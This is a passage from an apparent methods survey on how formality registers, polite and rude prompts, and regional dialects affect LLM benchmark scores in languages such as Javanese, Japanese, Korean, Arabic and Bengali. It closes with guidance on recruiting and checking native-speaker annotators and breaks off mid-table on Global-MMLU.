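Aji and Cohn attribute the Javanese result to the amount of text available. People use *ngoko* in everyday conversation, and the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly in the casual register, so a model's training data probably contains far more *ngoko* than *krama*. Speakers of Sundanese and Madurese use their formal registers more often, including online, which could explain why those languages show no general advantage for casual text.

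This explanation is plausible, but Aji and Cohn did not count how much text exists in each register. The Sundanese Wikipedia is also in the casual register, yet most models did better on formal Sundanese in the inference task. Similarity to Indonesian may also matter. For example, the casual Javanese *aku* is also an everyday Indonesian word for "I", so training on Indonesian could help a model with some *ngoko*. To test whether the amount of text explains the difference, researchers could estimate the share of each register in a training set, or train a model on extra *krama* and see whether the difference shrinks.

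Some of the difference may also come from how Aji and Cohn made and ran the test. The translation agency had 24 annotators for casual Javanese and 16 for formal, and 16 for casual Madurese and 8 for formal, so the two versions may differ in translation quality as well as register. Aji and Cohn also tried several prompts and reported each model's best result, which can exaggerate small differences. For questions without a passage, they counted a response as correct if it contained the answer text, so a model that replied to a *krama* question with the *ngoko* word for the right answer could be marked wrong.

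The instructions in LoraxBench were all in English, and most of the translated text was encyclopaedia passages or statements about everyday life. The benchmark therefore measures how well models understand text in each register. It provides much less evidence about whether a model gives a worse answer because the user addresses it casually.

### Experiments with polite and rude prompts

A separate group of studies varied how politely the user asks. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. They placed these instructions before more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. In English, the instructions ranged from "Could you please answer the question below?" to a threat that called the model a "scum bag". OpenAI's GPT-4 scored between 73.9%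 and 79.1%, with no steady trend. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 49% to 55% at the seven more polite levels and 28% at the rudest.

The Japanese part is closer to a test of register, because most of its levels differ in verb forms and *keigo*. The table shows the verb in each instruction and the scores of two OpenAI models.

| Level | Japanese for "answer" | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | *o-kotae itadakemasen ka* | 72.0% | 50.0% |
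| 7 | *o-kotae itadakemasu ka* | 72.3% | 49.7% |
| 6 | *o-kotae kudasai* | 72.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | *kotaete kudasai* | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | *kotaete* | 73.6% | 50.5% |
| 3 | *kotaeyo* | 72.7% | 50.8% |
| 2 | *kotaero* | 73.1% | 52.0% |
| 1 | *kotaero*, with an insult and a threat | 71.2% | 44.8% |

GPT-4's scores span only 1.7 points from the most respectful request (level 8) to the blunt command (level 2), and GPT-3.5's span 2.3. The insult and threat lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than all the changes of verb form. Both models did slightly better with less formal instructions, but some of that could be chance. The questions stayed the same at every level, so the experiment didn't test a full change of register. The models are also old. Each language had a different set of questions, so the results can't show which language is most sensitive to politeness.

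Later studies of newer models have mostly found small effects in English. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects. The paper calls the benchmark MMMLU, but its example prompts are in English and it cites the original MMLU. The researchers asked each question with no prefix, with a very polite one ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") and with a very rude one ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). They ran every version ten times and compared the three tones within each subject and model.

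Only four of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and all four were in philosophy or law. Chance alone would produce two or three. In the largest, Llama scored 3.2 points higher in philosophy on plain questions than on rude ones. No model's scores differed by as much as 2 points between tones when averaged over the three science subjects or the three humanities subjects.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) found that tone affected scores much more in two of the four models tested than in the other two. They took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added prefixes in seven tones, including flattery and death threats. GPT-4o's average score ranged from 79.3% to 81.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89.4% to 90.7%. GPT-5 nano ranged from 71.2% with a threat to 82.4% with no prefix, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 60.5% with flattery to 73.0% with a polite request.

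The extreme prefixes account for most of this. All four models' scores stayed within about 2 points across the neutral, polite and very polite versions. Small tests can also be unreliable. In Dobariya and Kumar's earlier study of 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. On the 570 questions, the difference was 0.2 points.

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, extended the question to Hindi and Spanish. Their PLUM corpus has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, sorted into five styles: friendly, deferential, challenging, condescending and plainly direct. An LLM drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers revised them. Annotators agreed well on the styles, with an average kappa of 0.83. Five models then answered each prompt three times (with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation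 and after a rude one), producing 22,500 responses.

The best style differed by language. Averaged over the five models, plain commands scored highest in English (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1), deferential requests in Hindi (0.55) and challenging ones in Spanish (0.59). Mehta and colleagues suggest that the models have learned different norms of conversation.

However, the scores average eight automatic measures of qualities such as coherence, grammar, conciseness and toxicity, and do not measure whether the answers were correct. The readability formula and the data behind the grammar checker were designed for English. Such measures may score Hindi and Spanish text differently regardless of its quality, so the lower scores in those languages are not evidence of worse answers. Even within one language, a style that leads to shorter sentences could score higher without being more useful.

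### Why rudeness in English says little about register

The English experiments can't be used to predict what happens when a translator changes *du* to *Sie*. Insults and threats add content to the prompt, and a model may refuse to answer, treat the message as an attempt to break its rules, or spend part of its response replying to the insult. Changing *du* to *Sie* adds no such content, and neither word is rude when used with the right person.

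The experiments also barely change the question itself, because the researchers put the polite or rude words in front of it. In Javanese, a change of register replaces words throughout the question and the options, so the difficulty comes from understanding unfamiliar vocabulary. Adding words before an English question cannot reproduce that difficulty.

Rudeness and casual grammar may even affect performance in opposite directions. If models do badly with abusive prompts, one possible reason is that exam questions are rarely abusive. But models did better with casual Javanese in LoraxBench, and casual Javanese is the more common register online. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation (2023)* points out that formality is largely a matter of judgment in English, while other languages have grammatical rules for it. An experiment on grammatical register therefore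 has to use a language with such rules.

### Checking Korean speech levels

A builder who chooses a register still has to check that every item uses it. Language models can do this badly. When Jeong and colleagues used LLM judges to test whether in-car assistants kept to an assigned Korean speech level, the judges often confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, which are both polite.

Jeong and colleagues compared eight judges' verdicts with human labels on 251 responses, each labelled by a majority vote of three annotators. On average, the judges matched the human labels 69% of the time, with 81% for *hae*, 71% for *haeyo* and only 56% for *hapsyo*. Three judges matched on 39% of the *hapsyo* responses. The annotators had accepted 21 of those 54 responses, which is also 39%, so these three judges may have accepted every *hapsyo* response.

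Adding a rule based on verb endings solved most of the problem:

1. A small language model splits the response into sentences.
2. A program looks at how each sentence ends. A *haeyo* sentence should end in *yo*, and a *hapsyo* sentence in *da*, *kka* or *o*.
3. If any sentence has an ending that doesn't fit the assigned level, the response fails.
4. If every ending fits, the LLM judge makes the final decision.

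The last step still needs a judge because the rule can't settle every case. For example, a sentence that ends in *da* could be *hapsyo* or *hae*. With the rule, average agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and agreement on *hapsyo* reached 0.97. GPT-5 mini's agreement on *hapsyo* rose from 0.48 to 1.00.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Jeong and colleagues added the rule after seeing the judges fail on this set of responses, then measured the improvement on the same set. The human labels are also less certain for the more formal levels, with a kappa of 0.95 for *hae*, 0.80 for *haeyo* and 0.65 for *hapsyo*. But the improvement is large enough that checking the endings almost certainly helps.

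Like the judges, the models that wrote the responses confused the two polite levels, often using one when told to use the other. A language model that translates a benchmark into Korean may make the same mistake, and a second model reviewing the translation may miss it. The rule works only for Korean. A German check could look for *du*, *Sie* and the matching verb forms, while a Javanese check would need lists of *krama* and *ngoko* words.

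### A paired-register design

To keep register from distorting a comparison, benchmark designers need to state a default register for each language and measure how much the choice affects results.

By default, questions should be worded the way speakers of each language address AI assistants. Asking every translator to "be formal" would not make the versions equivalent, because formal Javanese is rare in writing while polite Korean is normal in everyday conversation. The way assistants speak is also a poor guide, because users may speak differently. Jeong and colleagues describe *haeyo* as a frequent default for assistants, but Yin and colleagues note that shop staff in Japan answer politely even when a customer speaks casually. A builder would do better to study messages that users of different ages have agreed to share, and choose the most common register. If two are about equally common,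 the benchmark can use both. Questions meant to represent a school exam should instead use the style of local exam papers.

Native speakers then write a second version of each item in another register. A simple arithmetic problem shows what should change. "You have 12 apples and give 5 to a friend. How many do you have left?" could become either of these in German:

- *Du hast 12 Äpfel und gibst einem Freund 5. Wie viele hast du noch?*
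- *Sie haben 12 Äpfel und geben einem Freund 5. Wie viele haben Sie noch?*

The numbers, sentence structure and answer stay the same. The formal version has a small flaw because *Sie haben* at the start of a sentence can also mean "they have". The second sentence makes the meaning clear, but a shorter item might have remained ambiguous. It is best for one person to edit the first version into the second, because two people translating separately from the English, as may have happened in LoraxBench, will make other choices differently too.

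Some items sound natural at only one level of politeness. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context (2019)*, which tested whether translation programs keep a consistent level of politeness, made paired sentences by automatically switching the forms of pronouns and verbs. Before doing so, the researchers removed sentences addressed to several people, because the plural "you" can look the same as the polite singular, and sentences in which only one level would be appropriate, such as those containing "your honour", "mom" or "dude". A benchmark builder can leave such items out of the register comparison and keep them in the main test.

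The answer options in a Javanese question may need different words in each register, but their meanings and order should stay the same. All the options in one version should also be in the same register, because one that stands out may give away the answer. A test of register itself needs options in different registers. J-PragEval, a Japanese benchmark described in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models (2026)*, gives the model a situation, such as a junior employee speaking to a client's senior manager, and asks for the right verb form. The distractors mean the same as the correct answer but use the wrong register. This measures a useful skill, but it doesn't show whether a model solves arithmetic problems equally well in both registers.

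Native speakers who did not write the items should then rate how formal and how natural each version is, without knowing which register the writer intended. They should also confirm that both versions have the same answer. Automatic translation scores can't replace these checks. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* found signs that BLEURT, which scores a translation against a reference, gives higher scores to translations that match the reference's formality. A good casual version could therefore lose points only because the reference is formal.

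Each model answers both versions, and the benchmark reports the default score together with the spread, which is the difference between the two. Let *n* be the number of items, *b* the number that a model answers correctly only in the casual version, and *c* the number that it answers correctly only in the formal one. Then

spread = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 items and gets 60 right only in the casual version and 30 right only in the formal one. The spread is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If two separate sets of 1,000 items were used, the standard error would be nearly twice as large for a model that scores around 80%.

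Even a clear difference in scores between the casual and formal versions of an item might have nothing to do with register, because models can also respond differently to an ordinary rewording. Adding a third version, reworded in the default casual register, can test for this. If scores change as much between the two casual wordings as between casual and formal, register is probably not the cause.

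Builders don't have to pair every item. With the same rate of disagreement as in the example, 300 pairs would give a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is small enough to detect a 10-point difference like Qwen's in Javanese, but too large to detect the differences of 1 or 2 points between most of GPT-4's Japanese scores.

The spread then shows how much a language gap depends on the choice of register. If a model scores 90% in English, 84% in casual Javanese (*ngoko*) and 80% in formal Javanese, its language gap is 6 points in the casual register and 10 in the formal one. With *ngoko* as the default, the benchmark would report a gap of 6 points and a spread of 4.

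## Dialects and regional varieties

A benchmark in standard Arabic may show little about how a model handles the Arabic that people speak at home and type to friends, even if its register is suitable throughout. To measure that, builders write a dialect version of each item, which keeps the same question, options and correct answer but uses the wording of one region or group. A model's dialect gap is its score on the standard version minus its score on the dialect version.

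An item in *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) asks whether people's traits change with age. One of the distractors is "Only for women":

| Variety | "Only for women" |
|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | *faqat lada an-nisa'* |
| Emirati | *faqat 'ind an-nisa'* |
| Saudi | *bass 'ind al-harim* |
| Egyptian | *bass 'and es-settat* |
| Syrian | *bass 'and en-niswan* |
| Moroccan | *ghir 'and l-'yalat* |

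The Emirati version differs from the standard one only in its preposition, while the Moroccan version replaces every word.

### Why dialect versions are harder to make

Many dialects have no official spelling, so translators can't look up how to write a word as they could in a standard language. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) gave their translators a list of more than 20 spellings of one Egyptian word meaning "he doesn't say it". In a 2017 Google search, the most common spelling had about 26,000 results and the next about 13,000. Some writers follow the Egyptian pronunciation and others follow the related standard word, so a reviewer can't simply mark either spelling wrong.

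Speakers may also prefer the standard language for the kind of text that a benchmark contains. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) reports that people in the Italian province of South Tyrol use German dialects in daily conversation and WhatsApp messages, but do most of their formal writing in standard German. They could read an exam question in dialect, but they would rarely see one. A short question typed to an assistant is a more realistic dialect item than a page of contract law.

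Technical terms may exist only in the standard language. Textbooks in Arab countries use standard Arabic, although teachers often explain the material in dialect. Altakrori and colleagues therefore let translators keep standard terms and told them not to invent words to make a sentence look more dialectal. As a result, some items barely change. Across the benchmark, the Saudi and standard versions share 70% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 41% for the Moroccan and standard versions. A small gap between a model's scores on the Saudi and standard versions may mean only that the wording changed little.

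### Rewriting by native speakers

The most direct method is to have native speakers rewrite each item. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), 13 speakers of African American English rewrote 1,216 English problems in logic, maths, programming and planning. People with a computer science background rewrote the programming tasks. The speakers checked one another's work for naturalness, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no number or condition had changed.

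This method can capture vocabulary, grammar and ways of asking a question at once. But writers may shorten a sentence, reorder the facts or explain something more clearly, and any of these can change the question's difficulty. The risk is greater when different people translate the standard and dialect versions from English, as in the Arabic benchmarks.

In late 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models and model versions, which averaged 59.7% on the standard problems and 52.9% on the rewritten ones. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 89.2% on the standard problems and 86.6% on the rewritten ones. Some of the losses depended heavily on the prompt. On the planning problems, GPT-4o fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, but only from 76.2% to 66.2% when told to reason step by step.

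### Transformation by grammatical rules

A program can also apply a dialect's grammatical rules to standard text. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) does this for English using eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and how common each is in different varieties. For African American English, the program can change "She is always studying" to "She always be studying".

Rules that convert text into a dialect preserve the facts and most of the words, and researchers can apply them cheaply to thousands of items. They can also apply one rule at a time to see which feature causes errors. But these rules cover only grammar, so an Irish version would keep "linen closet" where an Irish person would say "hot press".

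Rules can also produce sentences that nobody would write. *VALUE* (2022), which introduced an earlier version of the tool, changes as many features as possible to stress-test models, and warns that this misses how speakers vary their use of dialect with context. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues give an example in *DialectLLM* (2026) from Trans-EnV, a system in which a language model applies the eWAVE rules. Its Irish version of a request for help with a linen closet includes "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?" Irish annotators called "thou" archaic. When Oh and colleagues asked linguists to re-rate the eWAVE features for their own varieties, only 34% of the ratings matched the database.

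Multi-VALUE had speakers check whether the transformed sentences were grammatical, and each of the 92 rules in its main results passed at least 81% of the time. A sentence can pass that check and still contain more dialect features than a real speaker would use in one question. The checkers were also unevenly spread across dialects, with 29 speakers of Chicano English but only one of urban African American English.

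Dialect rules drawn from speech may also fit written questions badly. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) took Korean dialect markers from recorded conversations and applied them to written prose. The rules applied only 22% to 62% as often as in real dialect speech. When the source sentences were written in a conversational style, the figure was about 80%.

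Lin and colleagues found that scores fell less when dialect features were added by rule than when people rewrote the text in the dialect. They concluded that rules miss part of what makes the dialect hard for models. That may be right, but some of the extra loss could come from ordinary rewording. Testing models on a version reworded in standard English would show whether it does.

### Correction of a model's draft

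A language model can also write a first draft for native speakers to correct, which is faster than rewriting from scratch. The model can supply local vocabulary that grammatical rules leave out, but its drafts can use too little dialect or too much. Oh and colleagues found that even strong models drifted back to standard grammar when told to use a dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that models exaggerate dialect features and imitate groups as outsiders would. It recommends rule-based tools instead, although these can exaggerate too.

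Models also confuse similar varieties. In Oh and colleagues' drafts, a model changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and "organize" to "organise" for Canadians, who spell it with a z. Native speakers can fix such errors, but some of the draft's unnatural wording will remain, as with other post-editing.

Oh and colleagues had linguists approve a list of words, spellings and grammatical features for each variety, then used a model to apply them to conversations. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the resulting conversations to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time.

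### The Bengali study

Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, used drafts and corrections to produce 400 questions in standard Bengali and nine regional dialects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the standard questions from topics and templates the researchers had chosen. These questions asked, in equal numbers, for definitions, contrasts between two things, facts and the uses of things.

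Another Google model, Gemma 3 27B, then drafted the dialect versions. For each question, a program gave the model similar pairs of standard and dialect sentences as examples. People translated the questions by hand for dialects the system did not support, and natives of each region corrected every version.

Nineteen openly available models answered all ten versions, writing in standard Bengali. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer to a dialect question with the same model's answer to the standard one. It awarded up to 3 points for understanding the question, 2.5 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 1.5 for clarity and 1 for suitable length. People rechecked the judge's low-confidence verdicts.

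| Dialect | Average of 19 models | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangail | 7.68 | 8.99 | 8.59 |
| Rangpur | 7.62 | 9.14 | 8.85 |
| Mymensingh | 7.57 | 9.19 | 9.22 |
| Kishoreganj | 7.29 | 9.14 | 8.75 |
| Barishal | 6.85 | 8.13 | 8.02 |
| Narail | 6.81 | 8.11 | 8.24 |
| Sylhet | 6.73 | 8.72 | 8.39 |
| Noakhali | 6.66 | 8.60 | 8.65 |
| Chittagong | 5.44 | 8.32 | 5.12 |

Chittagong's dialect is among the furthest from standard Bengali and Tangail's is close to it, so the ranking is consistent with the idea that models do worse on forms that are less common in their training data. Larger models did not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about the same as the 20B version in most dialects but 3.2 points lower in Chittagong. The judge had to give zero for a refusal or a response not mainly in Bengali script, so a modest number of these could explain much of that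 gap.

These scores measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that gives equally wrong answers to both versions can lose few points, as Sami and colleagues acknowledge, while a model with an excellent standard answer can lose more. The scores also lack a baseline. Two answers to the same standard question would differ somewhat and might not earn a full 10, so Tangail's score of 7.68 doesn't show how much of the 2.32-point loss is due to dialect. The differences between dialects are better evidence, because the questions and the standard answers are the same for all nine.

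Gemma 3 27B might have had an advantage on questions that it drafted. It had the highest average, 8.71, but GPT-OSS 20B was only 0.01 behind.

### Rule-made English varieties on three benchmarks

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, applied Multi-VALUE to MMLU, to the science questions of SciQ and to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google users. They changed only the questions and left the answer options and supporting passages in standard American English. They then tested three small models, of which GPT-4o mini was the strongest:

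| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | Share of solved MMLU questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% | – |
| Chicano | 87.2% | 97.6% | 65.4% | 4.8% |
| Appalachian | 85.7% | 97.2% | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Southern | 85.8% | 97.2% | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| African American | 85.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% | 7.7% |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% | 11.2% |

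Among the MMLU questions that GPT-4o mini had solved in standard English, it got fewer wrong in Chicano English than in any other dialect. Chicano English appears to lower overall MMLU scores the most, but this comparison is misleading because each dialect row includes only the questions that the rules had changed. The Chicano English row has 6,772 questions, compared with 11,672 in the standard row, and the changed questions may be harder.

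The last column can overstate the drop in accuracy because it counts the answers a model lost but not the ones it gained. Pan and colleagues report accuracy falling by up to about 20%. The largest such loss is for Google's Gemma 2B, which lost 21.6% of its correct MMLU answers in Singaporean English, yet its overall score was 34.1% in both varieties. Gemma was guessing often enough that almost any change to a question would turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

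Overall scores are the better measure here, and GPT-4o mini's fall by at most 3.1 points for every dialect except Chicano English. Pan and colleagues expect larger losses on text written by people, but caution that newer and larger models may behave differently.

The experiment is more useful for finding which dialect features lower a model's performance. Three rules caused much of the drop: using "it" for "there" ("It's a problem with the car"), dropping "is" before a noun ("She a doctor") and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied and the model had solved the standard version, that rule alone caused at least 45% of the drop produced by the full set of dialect rules. Developers could start by training models on these three features, which several American varieties share.

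### Parallel items in standard and dialectal Arabic

DialectalArabicMMLU contains 3,135 multiple-choice questions in 32 subjects. Altakrori and colleagues took them from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and had people translate the questions and answer options into five dialects. They tested 19 openly available models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-focused model, includes the benchmark among its tests of dialect understanding.

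Abo Mokh and colleagues built a newer benchmark, DAR-MGSM, from the 250 problems of MGSM-Rev2, the corrected maths test. Professional translators produced versions in standard Arabic and five dialects. The table shows average scores on both benchmarks, and the maths scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode switched off.

| Variety | Exam questions, 19 models | Maths, 11 models | Maths, GPT-5.4 |
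|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | – | – |
| Standard Arabic | 51.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 70.8% | 92.0% |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 66.1% | 89.2% |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 61.9% | 85.6% |
| Syrian | 46.6% | – | – |
| Jordanian | – | 69.1% | 93.2% |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 55.3% | 84.4% |

All 19 models scored lower on the exam questions in each dialect than in standard Arabic. The average gap was 4.2 points, compared with 10.9 points between English and standard Arabic. Translating the dialect questions into English with Google Translate raised the average score by 5.6 points, though two models that were weak in Arabic accounted for about two fifths of the gain.

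The maths results are less regular. GPT-5.4 solved eight more problems in Jordanian than in standard Arabic, which could be due to chance. The low Saudi scores are harder to explain, since Saudi was the closest dialect to standard Arabic in the exam benchmark. Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 also scored 7 to 8 points lower in Saudi than in standard Arabic. Faulty translation is one possible cause. In the final in-house review, 49.6% of the standard Arabic problems needed major edits or retranslation, compared with 4.0% of the Saudi ones. The Saudi translations may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have missed errors in them. A Saudi reader could help settle this by checking the problems that all three strong models failed only in Saudi.

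Abo Mokh and colleagues also made a localised copy of each version, with regional names, places, currencies and digits. Egyptian problems, for example, use Egyptian pounds instead of dollars. Localisation lowered the average score from 65.5% to 63.4%, but GPT-5.4's score rose slightly, from 89.1% to 89.7%. Having separate copies makes it possible to measure the effect of dialect apart from the effect of localisation.

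### The language of options and replies

If the answer options stay in the standard language, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, a model can use them to work out a dialect question it only half understands, which makes the measured dialect gap too small. Translating the options as well, as Altakrori and colleagues did, tests more of the dialect but allows more translation errors. A builder who wants to know how a model handles real messages could avoid the choice by using questions without options.

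Understanding a dialect and writing it are different abilities, and many speakers seem to care more about the first. Platzgummer and colleagues cite a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects who gave higher priority to technology that accepts dialect than to technology that produces it. In Oh and colleagues' study, linguists thought that models should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in eWAVE, depending on the variety. When native speakers of six varieties compared replies, they preferred those with only the features the linguists approved 81% of the time and those with the full set of users' features 4% of the time.

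Asking for replies in the standard variety, as Sami and colleagues did, also makes scoring more reliable when the test is of understanding. A test of dialect writing needs a different scoring method. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) rates meaning, fluency and regional correctness separately, so a fluent reply in the wrong dialect isn't counted as a good one.

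### Testing dialect or testing spelling

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that were common in their training data. A familiar word may be a single token, while an unusual spelling of it breaks into several fragments with little meaning of their own. A model that has learned a dialect word may therefore fail to recognise it in the translator's spelling.

LLM judges have the same weakness. When Sami and colleagues tested judges on translations into the Noakhali dialect, one translation differed from the reference only in its spelling of the word for "one". A native speaker gave it 10 out of 10, while two judges gave it 7 and 6. Even the best automatic measure agreed only moderately with native speakers, at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

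Altakrori and colleagues told translators to spell as they normally would, which is realistic but lets each translator's spelling habits affect the scores. Abo Mokh and colleagues also accepted different spellings, but advised keeping spelling consistent within each dialect. This removes some noise, but the results may then depend on a spelling that many speakers don't use.

A builder can measure the effect of spelling by giving models the same dialect items in two spellings that both occur in real messages. If a model scores 80% in the standard language, 74% with one dialect spelling and 79% with the other, then 5 of the 6 points lost with the first spelling are due to spelling. That loss still matters if many people write that way. A lower score on a spelling that only one translator uses is little evidence of how well the model would serve anyone else.

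### What a single language label hides

A benchmark labelled "Arabic" usually contains only standard Arabic, so its scores can overstate how well models handle dialects. In Altakrori and colleagues' results, the average score was 51.9% in standard Arabic but 45.0% on the same questions in Moroccan dialect. They warn against treating standard Arabic and the dialects as one language, citing Cohere's Command R7B Arabic, which had one of the higher scores in standard Arabic but labelled only 0.5% of the Emirati questions as Emirati. Yet it answered 55.0% of those questions correctly, more than in any other dialect, so a model can understand a dialect without being able to identify it.

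"Spanish" has the same problem, since a translator has to choose between words for "computer" such as *ordenador*, usual in Spain, and *computadora*, usual in much of Latin America. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study of dialects in 13 languages, including Spanish and Arabic. The performance gaps varied widely, so a result for one dialect is a poor guide to another. Models generally did better with dialects that were closer in vocabulary to the standard or had wealthier speakers.

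DialectBench, a collection released in 2024, is much broader, covering 281 varieties across ten tasks, but its labels can still be too general. Platzgummer and colleagues note that it includes Bavarian but not South Tyrolean, which linguists class as a Bavarian dialect, and that it covers only two of the five major Kurdish varieties. South Tyrolean also has no language code of its own, so people searching the main catalogues can't tell which Bavarian resources contain it.

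Parallel items can hide regional differences too, because they contain only what speakers can say in every variety. Beauchemin and colleagues instead collected 4,633 expressions from Quebec, such as *attache ta tuque avec de la broche* ("fasten your woolly hat with wire"), which means "brace yourself". Models had to choose the right definition from ten. Of 111 models, 66% did significantly worse on these than on 4,938 expressions from France, and 9% did significantly better. The two sets contain different expressions, so one may simply be harder. Still, a translated exam question would not have tested knowledge of Quebec expressions.

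An average over several dialects depends on which ones the builders included. Models average 47.7% across the five dialects in DialectalArabicMMLU, but would average 48.4% without Moroccan.

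## Recruiting native speakers and measuring their agreement

Nearly all the checks in the previous sections depend on native speakers, who correct translations, confirm answer keys, judge whether a sentence sounds natural and label responses. Published papers often include little information about these people. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main language-technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how well the annotators knew the language for only 24.0% of the tasks.

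### What "native speaker" should mean

"Native speaker" can refer to a person's history, proficiency or identity. *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics* (Cheng, Burgess and colleagues, 2021) found that language researchers use all three meanings, often mixing them and leaving the term undefined. Some researchers mean people who learned the language in early childhood, and others mean people with full command of it. In some communities, young people call themselves native speakers of a heritage language they don't speak fluently. *Finding our role* (2026), whose many authors include Cheng, says that such categories lack empirical validity. The label is a poor guide to whether someone can do a particular job, which is what a benchmark builder needs to know.

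Cheng and colleagues' paper describes Amy, an imagined 23-year-old who moved from Hong Kong to Toronto at age two and spoke only Cantonese until she was three. She now speaks it mainly with her parents, reads only a little of it and doesn't consider herself fluent. Amy is a native speaker by history, and researchers would call her a heritage speaker because she learned Cantonese at home in a country where most people speak another language. She could perhaps judge whether a short exchange sounds like family conversation, but she couldn't check a written chemistry question.

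A translator who has emigrated may have missed recent changes in her first language. One who grew up in Seoul but has lived in Berlin for 25 years might not know new school terms or the speech level that Koreans now use with AI assistants. She is less likely to have suffered attrition, the gradual loss of parts of a first language that someone rarely uses, because she works with Korean every day. A builder could have her translate the items and ask someone who lives in Korea whether the translations sound natural.

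Ingrid, another of Cheng and colleagues' profiles, is a 65-year-old native Dutch speaker who reads many novels, but she would be little help with the algebra item about Q(√2, √3, √18). Mathematicians in the Netherlands call a field a *lichaam*, the everyday word for a body, and a reader who didn't know this might "correct" it. Belgian mathematicians say *veld*, so even an expert has to know which country's readers the item is for.

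A recruiter therefore learns more from specific questions than from the label "native speaker". The questions can cover how well candidates read English and the other language, which variety of that language they use every day, when they last lived among its speakers, and what they have studied in it. *Native Design Bias* (2024) asked its 124 annotators about their level of English and how often they used it, and asked the native speakers how they had learned it. The answers are still self-reports. A short paid test on translations with known errors would show which errors a candidate catches.

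### Translators, verifiers, subject experts and labellers

| Role | Work | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Writes the translation or corrects a machine's draft | Good reading of English and good writing in the other language |
| Verifier | Compares another person's translation with the English | Good reading of both languages |
| Subject expert | Solves the translated item without seeing the key | The subject, as people teach it in that language |
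| Labeller | Judges responses or sorts items into categories | The language, written guidelines and practice |

One person can fill several of these roles, but preferably not for the same item, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. The subject expert doesn't have to read English. A physics teacher who sees only the Swahili version can't use the original to guess what a bad translation was supposed to mean.

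Labelling also needs speakers of each language, even when labels already exist for the English text. For *Pushback in a Haystack*, which studies how models respond to factual errors, two native speakers of each language checked labels based on the English text against the original responses and changed some of them. This suggests that machine translation can alter how firmly a model seems to contradict the user.

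Annotator coverage has four parts: which languages get any human check, which dialects and regions the annotators represent, what expertise they have, and how many of them see each item. A project can do well on one and badly on another. ScaLA, a grammar test in the Nordic languages, German, Dutch and English, creates ungrammatical sentences by deleting a word or swapping two. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, ScaLA's creator checked only a sample of the Danish sentences to confirm that they were ungrammatical. Some of the altered Icelandic sentences are still correct. Some of the supposedly correct Icelandic sentences come from parliamentary transcripts and contain the note *Forseti hringir* ("Speaker rings") in the middle of a speech.

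Language models are a weak substitute for annotators from different regions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between language models and human annotators was particularly low on translations in the wrong variety of a language.

### Who checked Global-MMLU

Singh and colleagues translated MMLU with Google Translate, had people correct some of its output, and used OpenAI's professional translations where they could. The amount of human work therefore differs greatly between languages.

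| Source of the translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| English original | English |
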